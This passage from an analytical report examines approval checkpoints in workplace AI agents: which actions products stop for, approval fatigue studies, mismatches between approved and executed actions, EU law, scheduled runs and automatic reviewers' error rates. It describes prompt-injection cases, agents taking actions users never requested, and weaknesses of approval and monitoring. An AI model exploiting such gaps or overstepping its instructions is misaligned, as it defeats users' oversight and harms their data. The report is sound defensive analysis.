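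| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Sensitive actions, such as sending, posting and scheduling | Preview or summary, with the risk level if medium or high | Approve once, don't ask again, approve all, cancel | Similar actions in the same conversation |
| Mistral Work | Creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting in an outside system | Details of the action, such as recipients and content | Continue, always allow, decline | One function, for the session or through a setting |
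| Google Gemini Enterprise | A checkpoint that a team has added to the workflow | Not stated | Approve or give guidance | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Every action, in the default mode | The command, or old and new text for file edits | Allow, deny, always allow | The same action in future |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Actions | Every call to an outside service | A bare request to allow the action | Allow or deny | None reported |

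The details for Claude Code and ChatGPT Actions come from Wang and colleagues' survey and date from April 2026. Claude Code is a programming tool, and ChatGPT Actions lets customised versions of ChatGPT call outside services. Anthropic's and OpenAI's work agents, Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work, may stop for approval at different points. The write-tools setting in Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector determines whether Claude can send email at all, not whether it asks each time.

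Mistral's rule is the easiest to state, but its guide isn't entirely consistent with it. The guide advises users to pre-authorise read-only functions so that Work doesn't pause for every lookup, which implies that some reads also trigger approval requests. If every read did, the supplier renewal would pause seven times instead of three.

Wang and colleagues found 15 products and four security plugins that ask for approval during a run, but only five research papers that propose it. Most of the products ask about single commands or calls. The most common options are "allow" and "deny", with an option to remember the choice. The most informative displays, such as a comparison of old and new text, appear with the rarer types of approval, while the typical request is one line containing a raw command. Where Cowork shows a preview, it is much better than that. The researchers relied on public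 documentation and included many coding agents, so their results are only a rough guide to office products.

### Who decides what is sensitive

An agent's maker can write a fixed list of actions that need approval, which is predictable if the list is complete and customers can see it. Microsoft's published descriptions of Cowork don't quite meet that standard. The application card lists sending, posting and scheduling as sensitive actions where it describes how the agent processes a request, but adds modifying files where it describes the safety features. A separate Microsoft Q&A page also includes file changes. These lists only give examples, so Cowork might still ask before taking an action they omit. But a company can't tell from them whether Cowork would ask before every spreadsheet edit.

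The tool's developer can also supply the labels. Mistral's "interactive" and "read-only" groups are examples, and Cloudflare's developers mark individual functions. In Cloudflare's example, the developer marks the function that creates an issue (a task or bug report) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Every other function from that connection would run without asking, including any the developer forgot to mark. Requiring approval by default is safer, because a forgotten label then causes an unnecessary request instead of an unapproved action. Letting an outside publisher label its own plugin is also risky. A malicious publisher could label a function that sends data as one that only reads it, and an honest one might mark too few functions for approval because it prefers fewer interruptions.

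A more basic limit of labelling functions is that the same function can be harmless or dangerous depending on its inputs. Sending a lunch invitation to a colleague and sending the contracts spreadsheet to a competitor both use "send email". Mistral recognises the problem when it recommends keeping approval for broad writes, and gives the example of a function that can save any issue.

Administrators know things that an agent's maker doesn't, such as which spreadsheet feeds the annual accounts. Wang and colleagues report that administrators of Cursor, a coding tool, can choose to allow an action, warn about it, require an additional check or deny it. Mistral lets administrators disable a whole connector, but each user decides which functions may run without approval. Microsoft lets administrators control who uses Cowork and which plugins it has, but doesn't list a setting for requiring approval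 of particular actions, such as edits to the spreadsheet that feeds the accounts.

Unlike the other methods, a model can judge each action with its inputs and context. The most promising result in the survey by Wang and colleagues is for RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when it estimates that the risk is high. In controlled experiments, it prevented all targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. But none of the products in the survey used it, and attackers who knew how it estimated risk might have more success. AutoPermissions predicts whether a user would approve a request and is right 85.1% of the time. That may be accurate enough to suggest an answer, but it is wrong in about one case in seven, which is far too often for the prediction to replace the person.

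Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, lets the agent ask when its confidence is low. This helps with ambiguous requests, but a model that is confident about the wrong recipient won't ask. It is probably better to require approval for a fixed list of actions and let the model add approval requests but not remove any. An injected instruction that fooled the model could then suppress only the extra requests.

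Some coding agents avoid most of these judgements by asking only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this reduced requests in Claude Code by 84%. It would help much less in office work, because nearly every useful write, such as an email or a calendar entry, has to leave the sandbox through a connector.

The user may be responsible for the outcome regardless of who writes the approval rules. In *Get started with Cowork*, the help page for the preview on personal accounts, Microsoft promises approval requests or a handover for sensitive actions, but also tells users that they are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf. That responsibility covers actions for which Cowork never asked for approval.

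### Four hard cases

An agent's message to its own user can be dangerous, even if it's a morning summary the user requested and already has access to everything in. In May 2026, researchers reported that Cowork messaged its own user without asking and that this could expose files (Willison, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Exempting messages from approval based on the recipient alone is therefore too simple. A maker could let the agent send its user plain text without asking and require approval for anything else. Microsoft's guide lists sending an email as a sensitive action but doesn't say whether this includes email to the user's own inbox.

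Mistral's rule clearly covers edits to a shared spreadsheet, since Work asks before it modifies a SharePoint file. Whether Cowork must ask depends on which of Microsoft's lists one follows. Even when an agent asks, the request may not show enough detail. "Update the renewal price in the contracts spreadsheet" accurately summarizes a script that changes one cell or five. Microsoft notes that some background operations, including scripts, run without showing their individual steps. A good request would show the old and new value of every changed cell, as coding agents do for text.

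Even that leaves out the effect on other people. A budget in another file may use the renewal price in this cell, and a department may be about to present that budget. Few agents could list every dependency, but an agent could at least warn that the file is shared and say who last edited it.

Microsoft's Cowork can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint. This restriction is more reliable than asking for approval before each deletion, but overwriting a spreadsheet can destroy the same information.

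Creating a **sharing link** changes who can read a file without sending a message or changing the file's contents, so a rule that covers only sending, posting, scheduling and modifying files could miss it. Mistral's rule covers it if someone has correctly labelled the link function as one that creates something. Microsoft advises users to check content before approving "send or share actions", which suggests that Cowork asks before sharing, although sharing isn't in its lists of sensitive actions.

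The approval request would need to show whether the sharing link works for named people or for anyone who has it, and whether they can edit. A link to a folder may also give access to files added later. The risk is easiest to miss when the link is part of an email. An employee who finds nothing wrong with the text in the preview could approve it without noticing that the link gives a supplier access to the contracts spreadsheet.

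A calendar entry with guests is also a message, and its description field can contain as much confidential text as an email. An entry without guests is a private note, and few people would want to approve each one. Microsoft treats scheduling as a sensitive action and shows a preview of the meeting. Mistral asks before creating an event and before accepting an invitation, which also gives the organiser information. It would be sensible to base the approval trigger on the guest list, with most weight given to outside addresses.

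Changes to existing meetings are harder. "Move my Thursday meetings" might mean five changes and thirty updates to other people's calendars. Approving each change separately is tedious, but an "Approve All" button makes it easy to accept a bad change along with the good ones. A single request that lists each meeting with its old time, new time and guests would be better than either.

Recurring meetings raise a further problem, since one approved change can affect every Monday for a year. Outlook mail rules are similar because they keep acting on new messages after the user approves them. Microsoft's Cowork handles this well. Before the user accepts a rule, it shows a detailed card explaining exactly what the rule will do.

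## Whether a person's approval is real oversight

An approval checkpoint guarantees that the agent stops. It doesn't guarantee that the person who then clicks "Send" has made a decision. The argument that approvals keep people in control has five premises:

1. The prompt shows the action truthfully.
2. The person knows enough to judge it.
3. The person pays attention.
4. The person can refuse without much trouble.
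5. The action that runs is the one that the person approved.

If all five premises are true, the agent won't carry out any action it asked about that the person would have wanted to stop. But most of the premises are matters of degree, and the failure of one can make the others useless, as when a person carefully reads a prompt that describes the wrong action.

Wang and colleagues give the best reason for involving a person at all: the request doesn't contain everything that makes an action right or wrong. An employee who asks for a reply to the supplier may know that the finance director wants to see the new price first, and no model can work that out from the text. They also cite experiments in which letting agents ask questions improved their success at tasks by up to 74%, though this is evidence for clarifying questions more than for approvals. They themselves complain that frequent requests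 turn users into "OK-button machines".

### What the prompt shows

In many coding agents, the model that chose the action also writes the description the person reads. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that an attacker who controls the model's output also controls the description. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed in 2025 that an agent can in this way execute a different action from the one the person approved. The agent makers they notified considered the problem outside the threats their products address.

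An obvious solution is to show the person the action itself. This works well for an email, because the person can read the actual recipient and text, but less well for code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an approval prompt for a setup script in which the command looks routine, but its effect depends on code that the prompt doesn't show. Uninformative prompts were a contributing factor in 31 of the 290 incident reports analysed in the paper.

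### Knowing enough to judge

Sometimes the action a person is asked to approve doesn't look wrong in itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor, who is the right recipient. The person would notice the problem only if they remembered the restriction and knew where the file's contents came from.

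The researchers tested how much a better prompt helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent in email, document and purchasing tasks. Half of the requests were harmful, and each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
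| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The extra benefit of organising those facts is uncertain; the researchers' plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the two fullest prompts.

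These rates may differ in a real office. Volunteers who see a harmful request every other time are probably more suspicious than an employee whose last hundred approvals were fine. But an employee knows their own instructions better than a volunteer knows a scenario, which should help. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

Another kind of mistake is approving an action that nobody requested. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often this happens, and its setting is the closest of these studies to office work. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action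 allowed 96 of 238 unrequested actions, or 40.3%.

Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is easy to defend because a user might want the help. Twelve let it read recent bank transactions and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and those approvals are harder to defend. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because participants took under two and a half minutes on average to make all their decisions. They may have been careless because they knew no real accounts were at risk.

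People are also poor judges of their own checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect and sometimes visibly failed. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies in which a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A company therefore can't learn much by asking its staff whether they check properly.

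Supervision does help in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone on manipulative websites and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

### Approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise an agent while it runs because they can't reliably catch its errors by reviewing its outputs. But checking more often to catch errors can cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless.

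The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. This is very weak evidence about how much attention they pay. If 1 action in 500 were harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would accept 99.8%. To measure fatigue, Anthropic would need to know what share of harmful actions people accept and whether that share rises as they answer more prompts, and the post reports neither.

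Anthropic has also studied how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a personal summary of the study, reports that this share passes 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users step in when something seems unusual.

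So experienced users seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action. This can be sensible for a programmer who can see the agent's work on screen and undo most of it. It would protect the supplier renewal less well, because interrupting the agent after it has sent the email is too late. Experienced users may also interrupt more often for other reasons, such as attempting harder tasks.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on how reviewers change over time. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. They approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, when they also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become lenient about everything.

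The agents' code may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly and don't claim to have shown a cause. They lean towards habituation because the reviewers also commented less, and they argue that people with well-founded trust would have kept inspecting as closely. That argument is weak, because people with good reason to trust a colleague check that colleague's work less.

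Software practitioners' accounts point more clearly to fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time, while others turn the prompts off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, where users accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. Mistral's "Always allow" and Copilot Cowork's "Don't ask again" options make it easy to choose a milder version of this.

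Security researchers knew about this problem long before workplace agents existed. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of a privacy tool and found that people were more likely to accept when it looked like a standard software licence. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app.

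*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest field study of browser warnings, recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings but only about a third of Firefox's, and between a tenth and a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Wang and colleagues give a higher figure for certificate warnings, more than 90%. The design of a warning clearly matters, and people can take even a common type seriously. However, a browser warning is at least a sign of possible trouble, while most approval requests from a work agent are about things the user asked for.

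Most of the recent data comes from coding agents and may not apply to office work. An email is easier to understand than a system command, and the supplier renewal needs about three approvals, while a coding task can need dozens. But programmers have tests that fail visibly and tools that restore old versions of a file, whereas no test catches a wrong price in an email. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also cautions that most of the controlled studies in this field use artificial checking tasks.

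### Sixty prompts a day

A calculation with assumed figures shows how much attention matters when bad actions are rare. Suppose an employee gets 60 approval requests a day for 20 working days, and 1 action in 500 is bad. The employee would get 1,200 requests, including an average of 2.4 for bad actions.

| What the agent asks about | Requests in 20 days | Share of bad actions caught when asked | Bad actions that get through |
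|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with an attentive reviewer | 1,200 | 90% | 0.24 |
| Everything, with a tired reviewer | 1,200 | 30% | 1.68 |
| The riskiest fifth, with an attentive reviewer | 240 | 90% | 0.67 |

The last row assumes that the riskiest fifth of the actions includes 80% of the bad ones, or 1.92. The reviewer misses 0.19 of these, and the 0.48 bad actions outside that fifth run without an approval request.

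More generally, let s be the share of bad actions that the agent asks about, r the share of those that the reviewer catches, and c the share that the reviewer would catch if the agent asked about everything. Asking selectively is better when s × r is greater than c. Here s × r is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so the company should have the agent ask about everything only if its staff would still catch more than 72% of bad actions at 60 requests a day.

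The result depends heavily on how well the agent can rank actions by risk. If the riskiest fifth contained only half of the bad actions, 1.32 would get through, nearly twice as many. The calculation also treats all bad actions as equally bad, although leaking the contracts spreadsheet is much worse than inviting the wrong colleague to a meeting.

Fewer requests may not make people more careful, either. Yan had a second group set rules in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They got an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the extra actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

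Part of that gap arises because strict participants could choose "never", so their refusals don't appear among the requests. But even with those automatic refusals included, about 60% of the extra actions went ahead. Perhaps people who had written their own rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, even though they had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so left most of the decisions for later.

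Asking for approval less often saves time, which a company could use for more informative prompts. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, 60 short prompts a day would take about 16 minutes, while 12 of the most informative kind would take less than seven.

### Refusing

Refusing an action should take little effort and prevent what the person objects to. In practice, the employee often has to explain what was wrong, wait for another attempt or write the email themselves, perhaps under a deadline. People do refuse when it creates no extra work for them. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve each action rejected about 60% of the extra ones. They also rejected some that the task needed, which someone in a real office would still have to do.

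According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way to do a task after a person refuses an action. This helps if the person objected only to the method, such as replying to the whole thread when one recipient was enough, but not if they didn't want to tell the supplier anything yet. A plain "Cancel" button doesn't distinguish these cases, so the person has to explain the objection in writing. Some practitioners also saw agents do more than asked within the workspace they had been given, with no approval request for the practitioners to refuse.

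Granting a limited permission can be easier than choosing between a plain yes and no. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. For the renewal, the employee might allow emails to this one supplier, without attachments, until the end of the day. ConLeash's developers tested it with only 16 people, so it's too early to know whether most users would set sensible limits.

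### Tying an approval to the action

The last premise, that the approved action is the one that runs, is mostly an engineering problem. Digital signatures have a similar one, because a person reads a document on a screen while the computer signs a file. Weng adapts the solution from that field and sets four conditions for a trustworthy approval:

- Software outside the agent works out what the action does from the action itself, ignoring the agent's description.
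- The prompt includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go and whether the action destroys anything.
- The agent can't alter, cover or answer the prompt.
- The approval covers that exact action and no other.

To meet the condition about exact actions, Weng's prototype computes a short code from the action when the person approves it and again before it runs. If the action has changed, the codes differ and the software refuses to run it.

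Working out what an action does is much harder. The prototype labels anything it can't analyse as "uninspectable" rather than letting it pass. When Weng tried it on 1,330 commands that abuse ordinary programs, it flagged 90.0% of them, but about two-thirds of those flags were the "uninspectable" label. It also put that label on 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands. Someone who sees the label all day will soon ignore it, so making prompts more truthful can make fatigue worse. Weng concedes this trade-off. The trade-off should be milder for office connectors, because a call to send an email has a recipient, a text and attachments, whereas a system command can do almost anything.

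Weng's prototype assumes that the agent can't get around the software or tamper with the prompt. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a more complete version for agents that work in a web browser. It works roughly like this:

1. Just before an action such as sending or paying, trusted code reads the real recipient, amount, file and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit.
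2. The code compares these with the user's request and marks any outside recipient or any amount that the user never mentioned.
3. The browser shows the details in its own part of the window, which the web page can't change. "Deny" is the most prominent button.
4. As the action leaves the browser, the code checks the recipient and amount again and cancels the action if either has changed.

In tests with 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. With the card, the agent still completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none of them. But a program stood in for the person, so the tests show that the card gives an attentive reviewer what they need, not how many real people would read it. Irshad and colleagues also leave for future work a systematic test of web pages that change after approval.

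In the supplier renewal, the employee asked the agent to "send the supplier a reply" without typing an address, so the card's check would mark even the correct address as one that the user never mentioned. If that happened with most emails, the warning would stop being useful. A company could reduce the problem by comparing the address with its own list of supplier contacts.

Even if the software saves the whole call and runs it unchanged, as *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes, the call can have a different effect later. Suppose the call writes 51,600 in cell F12, and a colleague inserts a row while the request is waiting. The agent then runs exactly what the employee approved and overwrites another supplier's price.

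*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem "stale consent" and proposes a trial run of risky actions, so that the person approves an effect, such as "the packaging supplier's price changes from 48,000 to 51,600", instead of a call. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the approval lists which records may change, how, and what must stay the same, and works only once. Asking again after every edit to a shared spreadsheet would give the employee far more requests, so the approval should depend only on the parts that matter, here the supplier's row and its old price.

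None of this would have stopped the invoice file from reaching the auditor, because the email was sent exactly as approved. For such cases, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data the agent used to make each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 harmful requests. When the researchers let it block actions by itself, the share of harmful effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. In that setup, the protection comes more from the monitor than from a person's approval.

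### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's standard for human oversight overlaps with the five premises. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires a company using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

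These duties cover knowledge, attention and refusal. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require the approval prompt to match the action that runs, although the Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 may cover part of that. It also doesn't set a catch rate for "effective" oversight. Awareness of bias is fairly weak protection by itself, because people can know about the bias and still miss an error. Yan's participants reported high control under every design, including the one that let most of the extra actions through.

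Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Its main duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

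Most office agents will fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applications, evaluating employees and deciding on promotions or dismissals, but not updating a contracts spreadsheet. If a company used a general office agent to rank job applicants, the system could become high-risk, and Article 25 could give the company the legal duties of the system's maker. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, but not systems that profile people.

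The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to office agents that handle personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions when a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented, with safeguards that usually include the right to have a human step in. A decision about a supplier's new price doesn't normally have such effects, but rejecting a job applicant may well. So it matters whether a recruiter's click to approve a rejection is enough to mean that the decision isn't solely automated.

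Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

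Suppose an agent drafts 40 rejections and the recruiter selects "Approve All" a few seconds later. The company would struggle to argue that a person had decided anything. It would have a much stronger case if the recruiter had opened the applications and overruled the agent on some of them. Records of how long reviewers took, which documents they opened and how often they disagreed with the agent would help show whether they had considered the decisions or simply approved them.

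## Scheduled and background runs, where no one is there to approve

One of the main reasons to buy a work agent is that it keeps working while its user does something else, but an approval checkpoint stops the work until someone answers. When Microsoft (2026) introduced its always-on agents, it promised that work would continue "even when your attention is elsewhere". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the same problem for programmers, who can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks before every command and file change.

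### Background, scheduled and always-on work

In a background task, the user has just made a request and moved on to something else but can still answer questions, so the worst result is usually a delay. Cowork's tasks take "minutes to hours", according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*. Cowork has a phone app, so the user may be able to approve an email while on a train.

A scheduled task starts at a set time, whether or not the user is at work. The user agreed to the task in general, perhaps months earlier, without seeing this week's emails. According to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a notice to administrators about scheduled prompts in Copilot agents, a schedule, rather than a person, can now start the processing of customer data. The agent's access to that data stays the same.

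An always-on agent decides when to start and, within the goals its user has set, what to do, so there may be no specific request to compare its actions with. This differs from products such as Copilot Tasks, which never starts a task the user hasn't asked for, according to Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks*.

The boundary between scheduled and background runs is blurry in practice. Scout, Microsoft's first always-on agent, runs stored prompts when a trigger fires. A Guide to Cloud, a practitioner's blog, shows such a prompt going through a customer inbox five times a day, which is in effect a scheduled task. Cowork can also start a run when an email arrives, so an outsider can choose when the agent works as well as what it reads.

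### What can happen when nobody answers

Suppose the employee turns the supplier renewal into a weekly task. Every Monday at 7:00, the agent reads the past week's emails from the packaging supplier, updates the contracts spreadsheet if the price has changed, posts a summary in the team's channel and replies to the supplier. The employee goes on holiday for three weeks.

If the agent waits for approval, it stops before updating the spreadsheet each time the price has changed, and the employee may come back to three requests to update the same cell. Approving them in the wrong order would leave an old price in the spreadsheet, so each new run should cancel any request left over from the last one. Waiting prevents unapproved actions, but the team doesn't hear about the new price and the supplier gets no reply for three weeks.

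A time-out ends the wait by treating silence as a refusal. The deadline should depend on when the action stops being useful. In this example, that is the following Monday, when the next run will read newer emails. The main risk is a half-finished task. If the employee, while away, approved the spreadsheet change but missed the request about the email, the spreadsheet would show a price the company had never confirmed to the supplier. When a request expires, the agent should report what it did and didn't do, preferably to a colleague who is at work.

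The agent can also finish without asking if it only prepares drafts. Several features Microsoft announced in November 2026 work this way. One of them, Today, writes replies for the user to edit and send, and the customer service plugin holds changes to case records until someone has reviewed them. In the weekly renewal, the agent would save its reply as a draft and put the new price in a separate "proposed" column. The employee could finish the job in a few minutes, though the draft may be out of date by the time they review it. Few suppliers expect an answer about a renewal within hours, so the delay would do little harm here.

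A standing approval lets the run finish. The employee could approve all later emails to the supplier when setting up the schedule, but this would cover text that doesn't exist yet, including a reply the agent writes in week 12 after reading an attacker's message. The agent may also keep using the approval every Monday after the employee moves to another team, so the approval should have an expiry date.

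People tend to make these permissions very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the coding agent's command-line version had written a rule that lets some system commands run without approval. The company counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules are nearly as broad. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which may be a reason to ask for approval during set-up. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they do seem to read them.

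The company can limit what the run can do instead of skipping a question. Ordinary software could let the agent read only this supplier's emails, write only in the price cell and post only in one channel, with no way to send email. It could also refuse any price change of more than 10%. The real increase, from 48,000 to 51,600 euros, is 7.5% and would pass. If the agent swapped two digits and wrote 56,100, the software would block the 16.9% increase. An attacker's false price of 52,000 would still get through, and a genuine increase of 12% would have to wait for the employee. Limits like these suit tasks with a predictable range of results, which are also the tasks that fixed automation handles best.

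Finally, a second model can approve or block each action in the employee's place. At 7:00 on a Monday, it could compare the reply to the supplier with the original request, but any bad action it missed would go ahead with nobody watching.

The best arrangement for the weekly renewal is probably to let the agent change the price within a limit and post in the team's channel, but have it save the email as a draft. The first two actions stay inside the company, where a colleague can correct them.

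### What Microsoft's agents may do alone

Microsoft's documents don't fully explain what a scheduled prompt in Cowork may do when no one is there to approve its actions. "Don't ask again" lasts for one conversation, which Microsoft presents as a way to limit the damage from a mistaken approval. But the company doesn't say whether each scheduled run counts as a new conversation. If it does, an employee's approval this Monday won't cover next Monday's run.

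The help page *Get started with Cowork*, which applies to both work and personal accounts, describes broader approval. Cowork asks the user to approve the schedule before activating it. Microsoft adds that for scheduled tasks, Copilot "may ask for required approvals during setup" so that the task can run unattended later, which amounts to approval that lasts from one run to the next.

The page leaves out most of what a company needs to know about that approval: whether it covers one recipient or all, when it expires, and what Cowork does if a run reaches an action it doesn't cover. The page also lists sending emails among the actions that users must explicitly approve or complete themselves. Approval during set-up probably meets this requirement, but a company should check by scheduling a harmless email to one of its own addresses. Users can edit, pause or cancel a schedule at any time.

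Microsoft says that Autopilot "can check with you before key actions", but its announcement doesn't list those actions or give a default. Press reports suggest that the user chooses them. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026) says that users can have Autopilot ask before important operations, and Computertrends' *Microsoft chce z Copilota udělat „nový operační systém pro práci* likewise describes a user setting for selected steps. If the user never changes that setting, Autopilot might therefore email suppliers without asking. Microsoft is firmer about shared workspaces, where it promises that Autopilot checks with its user before anything is final.

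Managers and administrators set other boundaries. In Mint's *Microsoft launches ‘Autopilot’ AI agent, pitches human control to win enterprise trust*, Microsoft vice-president Sergey Fayfer says that a project's manager defines what the automation may do and that "no task will work without clear prior definitions". His example is following up on a procurement order. Defining that task determines what the agent emails about, but not what it writes.

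Autopilot doesn't send or change anything during its initial set-up, when it reads up to 30 days of the user's emails, meetings, chats and files, according to Mynavi News. Administrators can also cap each user's spending, and Autopilot stops its automated work and monitoring when it reaches the cap. This limits how long a malfunctioning agent can run, but it is unlikely to prevent a single wrong email, which costs very little to send. The cap could also stop a useful task partway through, so someone has to be ready to take over.

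Colleagues can also mention someone else's Autopilot in a Teams channel and ask it for information or work. That colleague is present but may have no authority over the data, and the agent's owner may be on holiday. A checkpoint would have to send the approval request to the owner while the colleague waits.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint e lancia Autopilot*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said such controls are necessary because nobody can, by definition, trust so powerful a technology. He also said companies should separate an agent's intelligence from the authority they give it. Both TecnoAndroid and Computertrends note that Microsoft has not yet shown how well its safeguards work in practice.

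### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google's Gemini Enterprise mostly waits for a person, using workflow checkpoints and an inbox for agents' messages. OpenAI's shared workspace agents can continue after the person who started them has left. OpenAI also has an always-on agent called Dots. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026) compares Dots with Autopilot based on Microsoft's demonstration video, in which the two seemed to work alike, so the comparison is little evidence of when either agent asks for approval.

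Anthropic has gone further in replacing the person who approves actions. In August it made auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, and that enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to make this change. Its *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

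### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

Anthropic explains that in auto mode, Claude Code may read files and edit those inside the current project without going through the reviewer, since programmers can usually undo such edits. System commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the reviewer, which compares each one with what the user asked for. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check re-evaluates whatever the first one stopped.

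| Anthropic's test of the original version | Actions tested | Error rate after the quick check | Error rate after both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions from staff's real work, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, wrongly allowed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data, wrongly allowed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode far less annoying but lets more bad actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real cases in which Claude was trying to help and went too far. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

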